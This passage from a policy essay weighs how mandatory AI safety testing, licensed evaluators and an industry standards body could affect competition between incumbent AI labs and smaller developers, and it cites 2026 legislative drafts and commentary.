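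Free public testing avoids much of this conflict. The June discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have permanently established CAISI in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If CAISI tested every sufficiently capable model at public expense, a small company would not need to hire an evaluator, though long waits could still delay its releases.

The effect on competition also depends on who writes the standards. If governments or large customers began to require approval from the Standards Authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning, those three incumbents would control a requirement for their rivals to enter the market. Followers, independent researchers and public officials could share that power only if they had votes, not just a chance to comment. Licensing evaluators can prevent the race to the cheapest audit that Bullock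 fears, but if a regulator licensed only a few firms, audits would be expensive for small developers.

An expiry date would let lawmakers correct a rule that turned out to favour incumbents. The June draft would have ended its override of state laws on AI development after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Even so, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but judged it harmful on balance because the override was so broad.

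Even with free tests and independent standards, a follower would have to fix the problems that testers found. Some small companies could not afford to, so the rule would reduce competition as well as keep unsafe models off the market. A public fund could help these companies pay for safeguards, but taxpayers would then be subsidizing the followers' safety work.
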